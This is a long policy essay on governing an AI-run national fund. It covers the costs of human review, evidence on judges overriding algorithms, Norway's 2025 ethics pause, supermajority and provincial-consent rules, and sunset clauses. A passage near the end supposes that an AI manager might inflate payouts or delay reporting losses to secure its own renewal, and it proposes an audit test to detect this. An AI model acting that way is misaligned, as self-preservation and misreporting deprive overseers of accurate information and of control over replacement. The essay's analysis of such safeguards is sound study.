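Suppose an AI fund manager makes 1,000 decisions and gets 2 percent of them wrong, and each error costs the fund 100. Human reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, but they also overturn 5 percent of the sound decisions, which costs 10 each time. They stop 12 errors, saving 1,200, and overturn 49 sound decisions, losing 490, so the reviewers leave the fund 710 better off.

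If the AI improves and the reviewers stay the same, the result changes.

| AI's error rate | Saved by review | Lost by review | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1,200 | 490 | +710 |
| 1 percent | 600 | 495 | +105 |
| 0.5 percent | 300 | 498 | −198 |

Review breaks even when the error rate p satisfies p × 0.6 × 100 = (1 − p) × 0.05 × 10, which gives about 0.83 percent. Below that rate, there are so few errors to find that the reviewers' own mistakes cost more than their corrections save.

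The fund could respond by reviewing fewer decisions. Suppose that at the 0.5 percent error rate, four of the five errors fall among the 100 riskiest decisions. If the reviewers check only those, they save 240 on average and lose 48. They could also intervene less readily. If they overturned only 1 percent of sound decisions and still caught as many errors, the break-even error rate would fall to about 0.17 percent.

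### How well people overrule algorithms

The reviewers in this example may be better than real ones. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. People tend to reject good advice from algorithms and accept bad advice. London police using live facial recognition, for example, believed the system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. But Green also notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

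Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whom to release before trial and can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Their decisions are hard to check because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this partly by using the random assignment of cases to judges. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

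*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, notes that the study covered only 62 judges. The judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to detain defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how they will behave. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the first group picked out the useful parts.

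*Man and machine* also describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the algorithm's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time and made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see them. The trial tested whether advice helps judges, not whether judges improve on an algorithm that would otherwise decide alone, so it is less relevant to reviewing an AI manager.

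The evidence conflicts on whether people trust algorithms too much. Green warns that they do, while the review found no sign of it among judges, who often overrule algorithms. In Virginia, an algorithm's influence on sentencing declined over time. A fund's reviewers will catch few errors if they trust the AI too much and will overrule many sound decisions if they trust it too little.

The catch rate may also fall as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. People have less reason to stay alert when the AI is very good. If the catch rate fell from 60 to 30 percent, the break-even error rate would double to about 1.6 percent, and review would lose money at an error rate of 1 percent.

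Concern about blame may also affect whether a reviewer overrides the AI. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that judges who follow the algorithm take less of the blame if things go wrong. A fund's reviewer could approve a doubtful purchase for the same reason.

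These algorithms were much simpler than a current AI model, yet most people struggled to improve on them. But a fund can check its reviewers more easily than a court can check its judges. If a reviewer blocks the purchase of a listed share, the fund can track the share's price and work out what the override gained or lost. After a few thousand decisions, it would have some idea which reviewers belong to the useful 10 percent. This doesn't work for assets without a market price, such as private loans or factories.

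The fund could also hide known errors among the decisions that reviewers check and count how many the reviewers find. This fits Green's proposal to require agencies to publish evidence that their human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

It would help to ask reviewers what information they have that the AI lacks. A reviewer with such information, like the bank supervisor in the case of the bad loans, could first give it to the AI and see whether its decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the reviewer and the AI disagree about what the information means, and the board would want to know about that disagreement before it decides.

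### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that every error costs the same, but a fund's worst mistakes could cost far more than the rest. If one decision in 100,000 costs 1 million, that adds an average loss of 10,000 to every 1,000 decisions. The reviewers lost a net 198 when the AI's error rate was 0.5 percent, so they would only have to prevent 2 percent of these disasters to make up for that loss. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well, so a good record over a few thousand ordinary decisions is a weak reason to remove the reviewers.

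The calculation also treats errors as separate, but many may have the same cause. If five bad loans come from the same faulty data feed, and the reviewers have a 60 percent chance of noticing each one, they have a 99 percent chance of noticing at least one. If they only cancel that loan, they save 100. If they find out why the AI made it, they can fix the feed and prevent the other errors, including future ones. But if the reviewers use the same feed, they will probably miss all five.

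A third omission is political favouritism. In the first example, reviewers spoiled 49 sound decisions, all through honest mistakes. If they had spoiled two of them as favours to friends, at a cost of 500 each, the total loss would have been 1,470, more than the 1,200 the reviewers saved.

Sometimes overseers suspect a fault but can't tell which decisions it affects. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, suggests adjusting how much weight the AI's choices get instead of accepting or rejecting each one:

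actual holding = α × AI's choice + (1 − α) × reference choice

The reference could be a neutral default portfolio fixed in advance, such as a broad index. If the AI proposes putting 12 percent of the fund in bank shares, the index has 8 percent, and α is 0.5, the fund holds 10 percent. As evidence about the AI's reliability comes in, the overseers raise or lower α.

Dixon tested several ways of setting the weight, mostly in simulations but also in a replay of past markets. A method that kept adapting to new evidence did best overall, but simply moving back towards the reference worked better when the AI consistently performed poorly.

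A minister would find it hard to use this correction to do a favour, because forcing α down to zero could raise the fund's stake in the shipbuilder only to the company's small share of the index. But the method doesn't suit every decision, because a fund can't buy part of a power station that is for sale only as a whole.

### When the mandate is wrong

Reviewing decisions one by one doesn't fix a bad mandate, because each decision may follow the mandate perfectly. Suppose a badly chosen limit on shares costs the fund 1 per decision, or 1,000 over 1,000 decisions, even if the AI makes no errors. If each error costs another 100, an AI that errs 2 percent of the time loses 2,000 to errors before any review, twice the loss from the mandate. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, errors cost 500, half the loss from the mandate.

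In Norway, the mandate seems to matter a great deal. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the benchmark the ministry sets, and it calls the share of equities the most important decision. The figure exaggerates the ministry's influence, since much of the money paid in came from oil, not the choice of benchmark. The manager's own decisions also add up. According to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*, the fund would have been 400 to 600 billion kroner smaller without active management. The difference is roughly what the government withdraws in a year.

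An AI manager might find that its mandate is costing the fund money. It could then advise the ministry on investment strategy, as Norges Bank already does, perhaps with better forecasts. The ministry and parliament would still have to decide whether to change the mandate, because the AI might recommend a looser limit that suits its own methods better than the country's tolerance for losses.

### Norway's exclusions and the pause of 2025

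Norway has tried correcting its fund both company by company and through general rules. In 2004 the government set up a Council on Ethics to assess whether particular companies broke the fund's ethical guidelines. Until November 2025 the council could recommend that Norges Bank exclude a company or place it under observation. The bank then decided, and both the advice and the decision became public.

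Some of the guidelines concern products, such as tobacco and certain weapons, and others concern conduct, such as human rights abuses, corruption or severe environmental damage. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, by the Council on Ethics, describes the product rules as leading to exclusion almost automatically and the conduct rules as needing more judgement. In conduct cases the council sometimes sent consultants to investigate factories and plantations, and it let companies comment on a draft before making a recommendation.

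From 2015 to 2025, Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice. With 17 others, it took a milder step than the council had recommended, putting seven under observation instead of excluding them and following up with ten as a shareholder. Exclusions were reversible, and the bank lifted 20 of them. By the end of 2025, it had excluded another 65 companies without the council's advice, under a coal rule that the ministry introduced in 2016. That rule led to more exclusions than any other.

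In September 2025 the US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the fund's sale of its Caterpillar shares over Israel's use of the company's equipment in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund’s ethical divestments*. The council was also investigating several technology companies. The fund's six largest shareholdings were technology companies, which made up about a tenth of its value. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, argued that a fund barred from the world's largest companies "can hardly remain a global index fund", the pensions magazine IPE reported.

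On 4 November the government proposed pausing ethical exclusions, and parliament agreed the same day, by 85 votes to 17 according to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Three days later the ministry issued temporary guidelines and appointed a committee to review the rules (*The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, 2025). A change to the fund's investment strategy normally takes years, but parliament can suspend a rule in a day when a large majority wants to.

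The pause applied to every company, but Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025) reported that it would let the fund keep its shares in Microsoft and Amazon. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* criticised the pause for implying that a large enough company is safe from divestment whatever it does. Stoltenberg's argument still has substance, because parliament had chosen an index strategy and excluding a tenth of the fund would have changed it. But the pause was a blunt solution, because it also stopped new exclusions of much smaller companies over forced labour or corruption, which had nothing to do with the index.

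The pause also made decisions about individual companies harder to follow. The council now sends Norges Bank unpublished risk assessments, and the bank can still sell shares within its ordinary mandate, so outsiders can no longer compare the council's advice with what the bank does. Fouche reported that Stoltenberg has said having to publish a reason for each divestment "creates some dilemmas".

The committee delivered its proposals in October 2026. It wants the fund to keep publishing exclusions and the reasons for them, according to NHH, but the council would only assess the risk, and the bank would choose how to respond. Tveitdal (2026) reported in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that economic considerations could also outweigh ethical ones.

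The committee also proposed an exception to the ban on producers of nuclear weapons. It would cover companies based in the United States, Britain and France, Norway's nuclear-armed allies that are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exception is a general rule that would readmit a short list of defence companies. Stoltenberg's public reason for wanting it is that Norway relies on those weapons through NATO. Voters can judge that reason without knowing anything about the companies' finances.

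Replacing the old rules will take much longer than suspending them did. The proposals now go to public consultation, and then the government will present its own plan to parliament. Labour governs without a majority and needs the votes of the Greens and the Socialist Left for its budget, but both parties oppose the nuclear exception, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The right-wing Progress Party supports the exception, and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point.

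If an AI took over the council's work, the same rules could make the fund much stricter without anyone having voted for it. The council considered it unrealistic to assess every company that might fall under the conduct rules, so it concentrated on the most serious cases. An AI could examine all 7,000 companies in the portfolio within days and might find hundreds that meet the criteria. Before handing over the job, parliament would have to decide how serious a case must be, which had depended partly on how many cases the council's limited staff could handle.

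## Supermajority and multi-party consent

Norway's parliament paused the fund's ethical exclusions by 85 votes to 17. A supermajority rule might have prevented the pause if it required, for example, two thirds of all 169 members, since the 85 were only about half of them. The pause would still have passed under a rule requiring two thirds of the votes cast, because the 85 were 83 percent of those who voted.

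A supermajority rule protects the existing arrangement, whether it is good or broken. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and 55 of them want to redirect the fund into shipyards in their districts. A simple majority rule would let them, but a law requiring 67 votes would not. Now suppose the manager is buying bad loans owed by large employers in 40 members' districts. Those 40 vote against any repair, so the other 60, who want to replace the manager, are seven votes short.

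### Harm and delay

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of later votes they would be on. A higher threshold reduces the harm this person can expect from other people's decisions, and unanimity reduces it to zero. But agreement also takes more time and effort as the threshold rises, and the increase is steep near unanimity because each voter can hold out for most of the benefit. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

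A simple formula can represent this trade-off:

total cost = h × s + d ÷ s

Here s is the share of legislators whose objections a decision can override, which is one third under a two-thirds rule. The number h measures the harm a bad decision could do, and d measures the difficulty of reaching agreement, including any damage done while people wait. The total is lowest when s is the square root of d/h. If h is 36 and d is 4, the best s is one third, and the total is 24. It would be 26 under a simple majority rule and about 44 if a decision needed 90 votes.

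Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a 51 percent threshold. Because h and d vary, they concluded that different decisions need different thresholds, with near unanimity for those that could take away people's property.

Critics reply that a supermajority rule protects only minorities that are large enough to block a change and content with the status quo. Suppose three parties have 40, 30 and 30 seats. Under simple majority, any two of them can pass a law, so each has some bargaining power. Under a two-thirds rule, the two smaller parties have only 60 votes, so they are weaker because nothing passes without the largest party. The rule also makes it harder for a party that loses a vote to undo the result later by joining a new coalition.

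Under May's theorem, a result in voting theory, only majority rule meets four conditions, which include treating all voters alike and both outcomes alike. A two-thirds rule counts every vote equally, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out. But it doesn't treat the outcomes alike, because 34 votes out of 100 are enough to keep the existing arrangement. Levitsky and Ziblatt, in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, describe such rules as protecting the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights.

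Buchanan and Tullock also admitted that their argument has little relevance to a society with permanent, predictable blocs. An economy-wide fund might create such blocs. A 75-year-old, for example, can be fairly sure of preferring higher payouts now to a larger fund in 2060.

Another objection is that a majority of 55 that expects to lose the next election could pass a two-thirds rule before leaving office, and a new majority of 60 could not repeal it. Requiring 67 votes to adopt the rule would prevent this.

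### Canada's double test

The Canada Pension Plan, a public pension that the federal government and the provinces created together, invests through a separate board. Under section 114 of the *Canada Pension Plan*, a federal change to benefits, contributions or the investment board's own Act takes effect only with the consent of at least two thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least two thirds of the population of all the provinces. The *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* sets a similar test for federal regulations on what the board may invest in. A finance minister couldn't use a regulation to make the board buy shipbuilding shares unless most provinces agreed.

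Ontario can block a change alone because it has well over a third of the population. The four Atlantic provinces have less than 7 percent of the population, but they can also block a change if they all refuse, because that leaves only six of the ten provinces, one fewer than required.

Large changes are still possible. Parliament passed an expansion of the pension in 2016, and the government brought it into force the following March with an order that sets out the consent rule, published in the *Canada Gazette*, Vol. 151, No. 6 (2017). But the rule also applies to trivial repairs. One section of the board's Act required the board to follow tax rules that limited foreign property to about 30 percent of an investor's holdings. The section had no effect after Parliament repealed those tax rules in 2005. In 2009 John Butler, the board's general counsel, told a parliamentary committee that even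 deleting this section required the provinces' consent.

The consent procedure also needed fixing. The provinces had approved a 2007 regulation before it went to the federal cabinet, and a lawyer for another parliamentary committee thought this was the wrong order. Butler explained that the bill would let the provinces approve regulations before they went to the cabinet, and would confirm that all earlier regulations were valid.

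Section 114 also delays changes to contribution rates and the general level of benefits until at least January of the third year after the government gives parliament notice. If a minister gave notice in December 2026, the changes could not take effect until January 2029. Rogoff argued that delegation works if taking the power back is slow enough, and this delay would outlast most temptations to raise payouts just before an election.

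The consent rule doesn't cover a province that wants to leave and set up its own pension. A private member's bill from 2025, *An Act to amend the Canada Pension Plan*, would require two thirds of the provinces still in the plan to agree first. In June 2026, a member of parliament from Alberta presented a petition for the same change, signed by more than 6,000 Canadians (openparliament.ca, 2026). Without such a rule, a large province can gain influence over the others by threatening to leave.

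### Alaska's locked principal

In 1976, more than two thirds of Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the principal of its Permanent Fund. Legislators can't spend the principal without another amendment, but they can spend the fund's investment income, which goes into an earnings reserve, by simple majority, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation issues warning to Alaska lawmakers*.

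Since 1982 Alaska has used these earnings to pay residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the legislature followed the legal formula and set aside about $1.36 billion for it, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half. Each eligible resident received $1,022. Legislators could have overridden the veto with three quarters of their votes, but they didn't vote on an override.

A sitting senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the formula to operate without a yearly budget decision. The state's supreme court disagreed. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Justice Winfree (2017) wrote that spending from the fund's income must go through the normal budget process and that the governor can veto it.

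Since the 2019 fiscal year, the legislature has used the unprotected account to support the state budget as well as dividends, under a rule that ties the yearly draw to the fund's market value. In *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska*, a paper for the fund's trustees, Rietveld (2024) warned that the account could run out within three to five years if returns were poor. The account held 16.7 times the next year's distributions in 2017 and only 2.9 times in 2023.

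State law also calls for a yearly transfer from earnings to principal to offset inflation. Legislators made this transfer routinely for decades, but from 2016 they skipped some years and made large catch-up transfers in others. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026) reported that they again provided no money for it in fiscal year 2026. The principal was $59.4 billion that June, so inflation of 3 percent would call for a transfer of about $1.8 billion. The constitution bars legislators from spending the principal but doesn't require them to preserve its purchasing power.

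The Alaska Permanent Fund's trustees want to merge its two accounts and write a limit on yearly withdrawals into the state constitution. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, this would have raised the protected share of the fund from 73 to 95 percent, based on March 2025 figures. Keithley (2026) objects in *The fiscal amendment* that the state could then keep withdrawing money in bad years by using principal that is now locked. If both claims are right, a merger would protect more of the fund from one large raid but less of it from steady withdrawals during a long slump.

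Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins plans to seek an amendment. Keithley would support a merger only if the constitution also guaranteed the dividend and capped state spending. Walker, the governor who halved the dividend, has proposed ending it with a single $10,000 payment, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla'* (Stone, 2026).

A fund with an AI manager could have the same weakness. If amending the mandate took 67 votes but a minister alone could change the AI's instructions or data sources, the minister would have little reason to seek an amendment.

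A locked rule can also become outdated. Minnesota's constitution limited payments from the state's school fund to interest and dividends. These came to about 2.5 percent of the fund a year, while the fund grew by nearly 8 percent a year, according to *What Constitutional Amendment?* by Indivisible Twin Cities (2026), a group campaigning for change. Rietveld notes that long-term funds commonly spent such income in the early 1980s, when interest rates were high. Rates then fell, and the income no longer matched what a fund could afford to pay. Dernbach (2026) reports in *Minnesota voters approve school funding boost without raising taxes* that the state's voters approved larger payments in November 2026. This looks like a sensible repair, but voters might also approve payments that a fund couldn't afford.

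### Different thresholds for different corrections

A legislature could require few votes to stop the manager, more to replace it and the most to redirect it. The earlier formula supports this if the costs differ in the right way.

| Correction | Harm if misused (h) | Difficulty of agreeing, and damage from waiting (d) | Best threshold, out of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 3.6 | 40 |
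| Replace | 25 | 4 | 60 |
| Redirect | 36 | 4 | 67 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible. Stopping the manager briefly by mistake does limited harm, while waiting could be expensive if it buys more bad loans every day. A new goal can redirect the whole fund for years and is rarely urgent.

Under these rules, the 55 members who want money for their shipyards can stop the manager but can't replace or redirect it. The 60 who want to end the bad lending can stop the manager and then install a new one, and the 40 members with borrowers in their districts can no longer block them. But if the fault is in the mandate, fixing it still takes 67 votes, so the 40 can still block the change.

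Replacing an AI manager is also hard to distinguish from redirecting it. A majority of 60 could leave the mandate unchanged but install a version that classifies shipyards as prudent investments. Auditors could compare the two versions on past decisions. If the new one moved more than, say, 2 percent of the fund into any one industry, the law could treat the change as a redirection and require 67 votes.

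### Holding the fund to ransom

A low threshold for stopping the manager gives a minority leverage. If a stop also halts payouts, 40 legislators can threaten to cut off every household's income unless they get a shipyard. This makes h, the harm from misuse in the formula, much larger. If h rises from 10 to 90, the best threshold for a stop rises from 40 votes to 80, which may be too many to get in time.

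The law can reduce the harm by guaranteeing payouts during a stop and by moving the fund into its neutral default portfolio, such as a broad index. Suppose a $1 trillion fund pays households 3 percent a year, or $2.5 billion a month, and its AI manager earns half a percentage point a year more than the index. With both protections, a month's stop costs the fund about $0.4 billion in lost returns, plus trading expenses, and households still get their $2.5 billion, so the 40 legislators have much less to bargain with.

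The threat gets stronger as the manager gets better. If the AI beat the index by 3 percentage points a year, stopping it for a month would cost $2.5 billion, as much as the payouts. An economy-wide fund would have no outside index to move into, and someone would still have to run its factories during the stop.

If the manager has overvalued its loans, a guaranteed payout formula that relies on the manager's figures would keep paying out gains the fund never made. The formula should therefore use an outside auditor's valuation.

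The rule for ending a stop matters as much as the rule for starting one. If the manager can resume only with 60 votes, 41 legislators can keep it switched off indefinitely, which amounts to replacing it without the votes required to replace it. If the stop instead expires after 30 days unless 60 legislators renew it, 41 can let a dangerous manager resume by blocking renewal. The law could let a simple majority renew the stop, or extend it automatically if the auditor confirms a fault.

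### Consent from separate bodies

The law can require several bodies to agree to a change, instead of requiring more votes in one legislature. Suppose three bodies each approve 20 percent of harmful changes. If they judge independently, all three approve only 0.8 percent of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same report or want the same thing, the figure could be close to 20 percent. But if each body independently rejects 10 percent of good changes, about 27 percent of those fail to get all three approvals.

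Alaska's dividend shows how weak this protection can be when two bodies share an interest. The governor cut the dividend in 2016 and the legislature cut it in 2017, according to the Alaska Department of Law. Both had to find money for the same state budget, so neither protected the residents who expected the full amount.

Canada's provinces have more reason to disagree. A rule that favoured shipyards in Nova Scotia would do nothing for Alberta, which could refuse its consent. But a rule that reserved money for projects in every province might please them all, and future pensioners would bear any losses.

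A court or an auditor can be a useful third party if its legal role is limited to questions it is competent to judge. An auditor can say whether the loans are worth what the manager claims, and a court can say whether a minister followed the required procedure. In New Zealand, the court ruled on the Guardians' vague policies without choosing any investments. Neither is suited to deciding how much risk a country should take, and if an auditor had a veto over the mandate, politicians would have a strong reason to control who becomes auditor.

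A minister who can appoint and dismiss the auditor may in effect control both votes. An auditor can also lose its independence without any political pressure, for instance by checking the loan book with the same AI model that bought the loans.

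## Sunset clauses and periodic renewal

If replacing a fund manager takes a two-thirds vote, 40 legislators out of 100 can protect one that is buying bad loans. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. If the manager's authority expired this year and renewal took a simple majority, the other 60 legislators could remove it by voting no, and the 40 would need 11 more votes to keep it.

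An end date can matter even without a two-thirds rule, because changing a law usually takes more than a majority in one house. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate in the first US Congress about whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal for an end date won.

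When a charter has an end date, the president or a single house of Congress can end it by blocking its renewal. The first two national banks of the United States had 20-year charters. In 1811 the First Bank's renewal failed by one vote in the House of Representatives and by the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. In 1832 both houses voted to renew the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and the charter ran out in 1836. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal it, and Congress wanted to keep the bank.

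The effect on a fund depends on whose power expires. If the manager's authority expires, people can remove a bad manager more easily, but politicians also get a regular chance to threaten a good one. If a minister's power to override the manager expires, the fund becomes better insulated from politics, but the minister may need that power in a later crisis and no longer have it.

### What has happened at renewal

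Texas has put end dates on its state agencies since 1977. A 12-member legislative commission holds public hearings on each agency and recommends changes. Most agencies close unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. In its guide, the commission described a 12-year cycle covering more than 150 agencies (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, 2008).

Sunset reviews in Texas have mostly changed agencies rather than abolished them. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 percent) and abolished another 54 (9 percent) but moved or merged their work. Since 2001, 80 percent of the commission's recommendations have become law. The commission is reporting on its own success, and the legislature might have made some of the changes without a deadline.

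Legislators find it hard to close an essential agency. In 2009 the bill to continue Texas's transport department failed, and the legislature needed a special session to keep the department running, according to the Texas Comptroller. In 2025 legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill, but they had another department ready to run the lottery.

In Canada, the central bank and the government renew their agreement on the inflation target every five years. The current agreement ends on 31 December 2026 (Bank of Canada, 2021), and the next one keeps the 2 percent target until December 2031 (Bank of Canada, *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*). The bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, had already ruled out reviewing the target more than a year before this renewal (CP24, *Bank of Canada governor will not review 2% inflation target next year*, 2025). The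 bank instead studied narrower questions, such as how to measure underlying inflation when prices are volatile.

An uneventful renewal may be a success for an inflation target, which works partly because people expect it to last. But it is weak evidence of how a renewal would go if the government badly wanted a different target.

The *Pension Schemes Act 2026* (2026) lets the British government require certain private workplace pension schemes to hold assets such as infrastructure, property and unlisted shares. The power and any rule made under it expire at the end of 2035. A rule can cover at most 10 percent of a scheme's main default funds, which hold the savings of people who mostly haven't chosen their own investments. At most 5 percent can be reserved for assets linked to the UK. Ministers can use the power only once, not before 2028, and only after publishing a report on matters including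 the effect on savers. A scheme can get an exemption if it reasonably concludes that complying would probably not be in its members' best interests.

The House of Lords accepted the power only after the bill had gone back and forth between the two houses four times, according to Stapleton, in *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent*. The government made concessions on the caps and dates. If ministers haven't used the power by the end of 2032, it lapses, three years earlier than in a previous version, according to Shoosmiths' *Pension Schemes Act 2026*. The government has said it doesn't intend to use the power unless the industry misses its own voluntary targets. As in Lohmann's model of central banking, the threat of using it may therefore shift investment even if ministers never do, and the end date limits how long the threat can last.

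The Act requires ministers to review the effects of the rule within five years of its start, but both the rule and the duty to review it are due to expire at the end of 2035. If the rule started in 2032, the review would not be due until 2037, so ministers could let both expire without publishing one.

Wider evidence on sunsets is mixed. About half the US states passed sunset laws for their agencies after 1976, but enthusiasm soon faded because the reviews took a lot of work and the benefits were uncertain. Gersen found that Congress renews some temporary measures and lets others lapse. It extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring, but let a tax break for legal services lapse in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004. Without a systematic count, these examples can't show which outcome is typical.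 Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that sunsets don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

### If nobody renews

A national fund can't cease to exist overnight, so the law has to specify who or what takes over when the manager's authority lapses. The choice of fallback also determines whether the threat of a lapse is believable. Suppose keeping a faulty manager for another term would do 5 units of harm, and a lapse would do 20 because payments to households would stop. Legislators would renew the manager. If a good fallback reduced the harm from a lapse to 2, they could let the manager's authority lapse.

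The simplest fallback is the neutral default portfolio, since an index leaves a minister little room for favours. But everyone knows the expiry date, so if renewal looked unlikely, other investors could sell the same assets first and push down the price. Moving the money gradually would help. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind down, according to doc.surf's *Sunset Advisory Commission*.

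Human managers could handle loans and buildings, which no share index covers, and could respond to a crisis. They would need access to the fund's data and would have to be ready to take over on the day the AI's mandate lapsed. A minister would also have a reason to want a lapse if the human managers were more willing than the AI to buy the failing shipbuilder's shares.

A short extension is the best option when parliament is too busy to consider renewal, because the fund doesn't have to sell anything. But it keeps a faulty manager in charge, and legislators can keep granting extensions to avoid a decision. Congress extended parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, for three months in late 2005 and then renewed most of them in March 2006. A fund law could allow one three-month extension, during which the manager could not buy assets that are hard to sell. After that, the fund's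 listed shares would move into the index and people would take over the rest.

An economy-wide fund has no such index, so after a lapse its factories and data centres might instead stay under their existing managers, with large purchases and sales forbidden until the legislature chose a new fund manager.

### The term and the evidence

With a shorter term, reviewers find faults sooner, but each renewal takes work and unsettles the fund. Suppose a renewal costs 8 units. Suppose also that a fault only a renewal review would find appears once every ten years on average, and costs 10 units a year until the review. With a four-year term, renewals cost 2 units a year. A fault lasts two years on average before the review, so it costs 20 units, or 2 a year when spread over ten years. The total is 4 units a year, compared with 8.5 for a one-year term and about 6.7 for a 12-year term. If such faults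 appeared four times as often, a two-year term would be better than a four-year one.

But a few years of returns are weak evidence of a manager's skill. Suppose a manager beats the index by half a percentage point a year on average, and luck typically moves each year's result by one point in either direction. The manager still has about a 16 percent chance of trailing the index over four years. Over 12 years the chance falls to about 4 percent, but few people would want to wait that long to remove a bad manager.

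The reviewers therefore need evidence about the manager's decisions as well as its returns. Tests on simulated markets could compare an AI manager with its possible replacements, and an outside auditor could report its own valuations of the fund's assets and every limit the manager broke. Legislators should receive this evidence months before the vote, so they have time to prepare a replacement. The board could comment on the evidence but shouldn't produce it, since the board chose the manager or at least kept it.

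The US constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to debate the army in front of the voters, with the opposition ready to raise the alarm. A vote on renewing the fund could likewise force public debate about a problem that specialists have known about for years. But Gersen warns that legislators may examine a temporary arrangement less carefully because they expect another chance to fix it.

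### Lobbying on a schedule

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Madison objected that lobbying and bargaining before each expiry would bring instability. This objection is serious for a fund, because insulation is meant to keep such bargaining away from its investments.

Gersen points out that a temporary favour is worth less to a lobbyist than a permanent one. Suppose a rule that makes the fund buy from local shipyards is worth 1 a year to their owners, who value each year at 90 percent of the one before. A permanent rule is worth 10 to them, and a four-year rule about 3.4. They would spend less to win the four-year rule but would have to spend again at each renewal. If they always won, the series of four-year rules would also be worth 10, so the public gains from the end date only if some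 renewals fail. Each new group of legislators would also get a chance to ask for donations. Smaller interest groups could afford to compete for a four-year rule, which might increase total lobbying.

A manager can also lobby for its own renewal. The Second Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, asked for renewal four years early, just before the 1832 election, hoping Jackson wouldn't dare refuse. After Jackson won and began moving the government's deposits elsewhere, Biddle cut lending sharply, partly to pressure Congress. An AI manager trained to stay in its job might raise payouts before a renewal or delay reporting a loss. Auditors could look for this by giving copies of the AI different expiry dates and checking whether their decisions differ.

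Renewals could take place outside election years if the term fits the electoral calendar. With elections every four years, one in four renewals of a five-year term would fall in an election year, while renewals of a four-year term could always fall midway between elections. A country where the government can call an early election would need a rule that moves the renewal, because otherwise the prime minister could time an election to coincide with it. If several managers share the fund, their terms could end in different years, so that no single renewal vote covers all the money.

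A fund law could also limit legislators to a yes-or-no vote on renewal, without amendments. This would stop them from adding a duty to support shipyards to the renewal bill, although a legislator could still trade a yes vote for help with another bill. But they also couldn't use the bill to fix problems, and Texas gets most of its results from changes written into renewal bills. The law could have legislators vote first on proposed changes to the mandate, under the usual stricter voting rule, and then vote yes or no on renewing the manager.

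### Renewal after an event

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose sunset clauses on the authority of AI systems to make decisions. They argue more broadly that some AI systems now hold power in society much as states and companies do, and need similar checks. They compare the clauses to emergency powers, which expire unless somebody renews them. The comparison omits a difficulty for funds, which need someone to manage them every day, whereas a government can often let an emergency power lapse and go back to ordinary law. The proposal is a single line in a list of possible checks, and they don't specify how long the authority should last or what should replace the AI.

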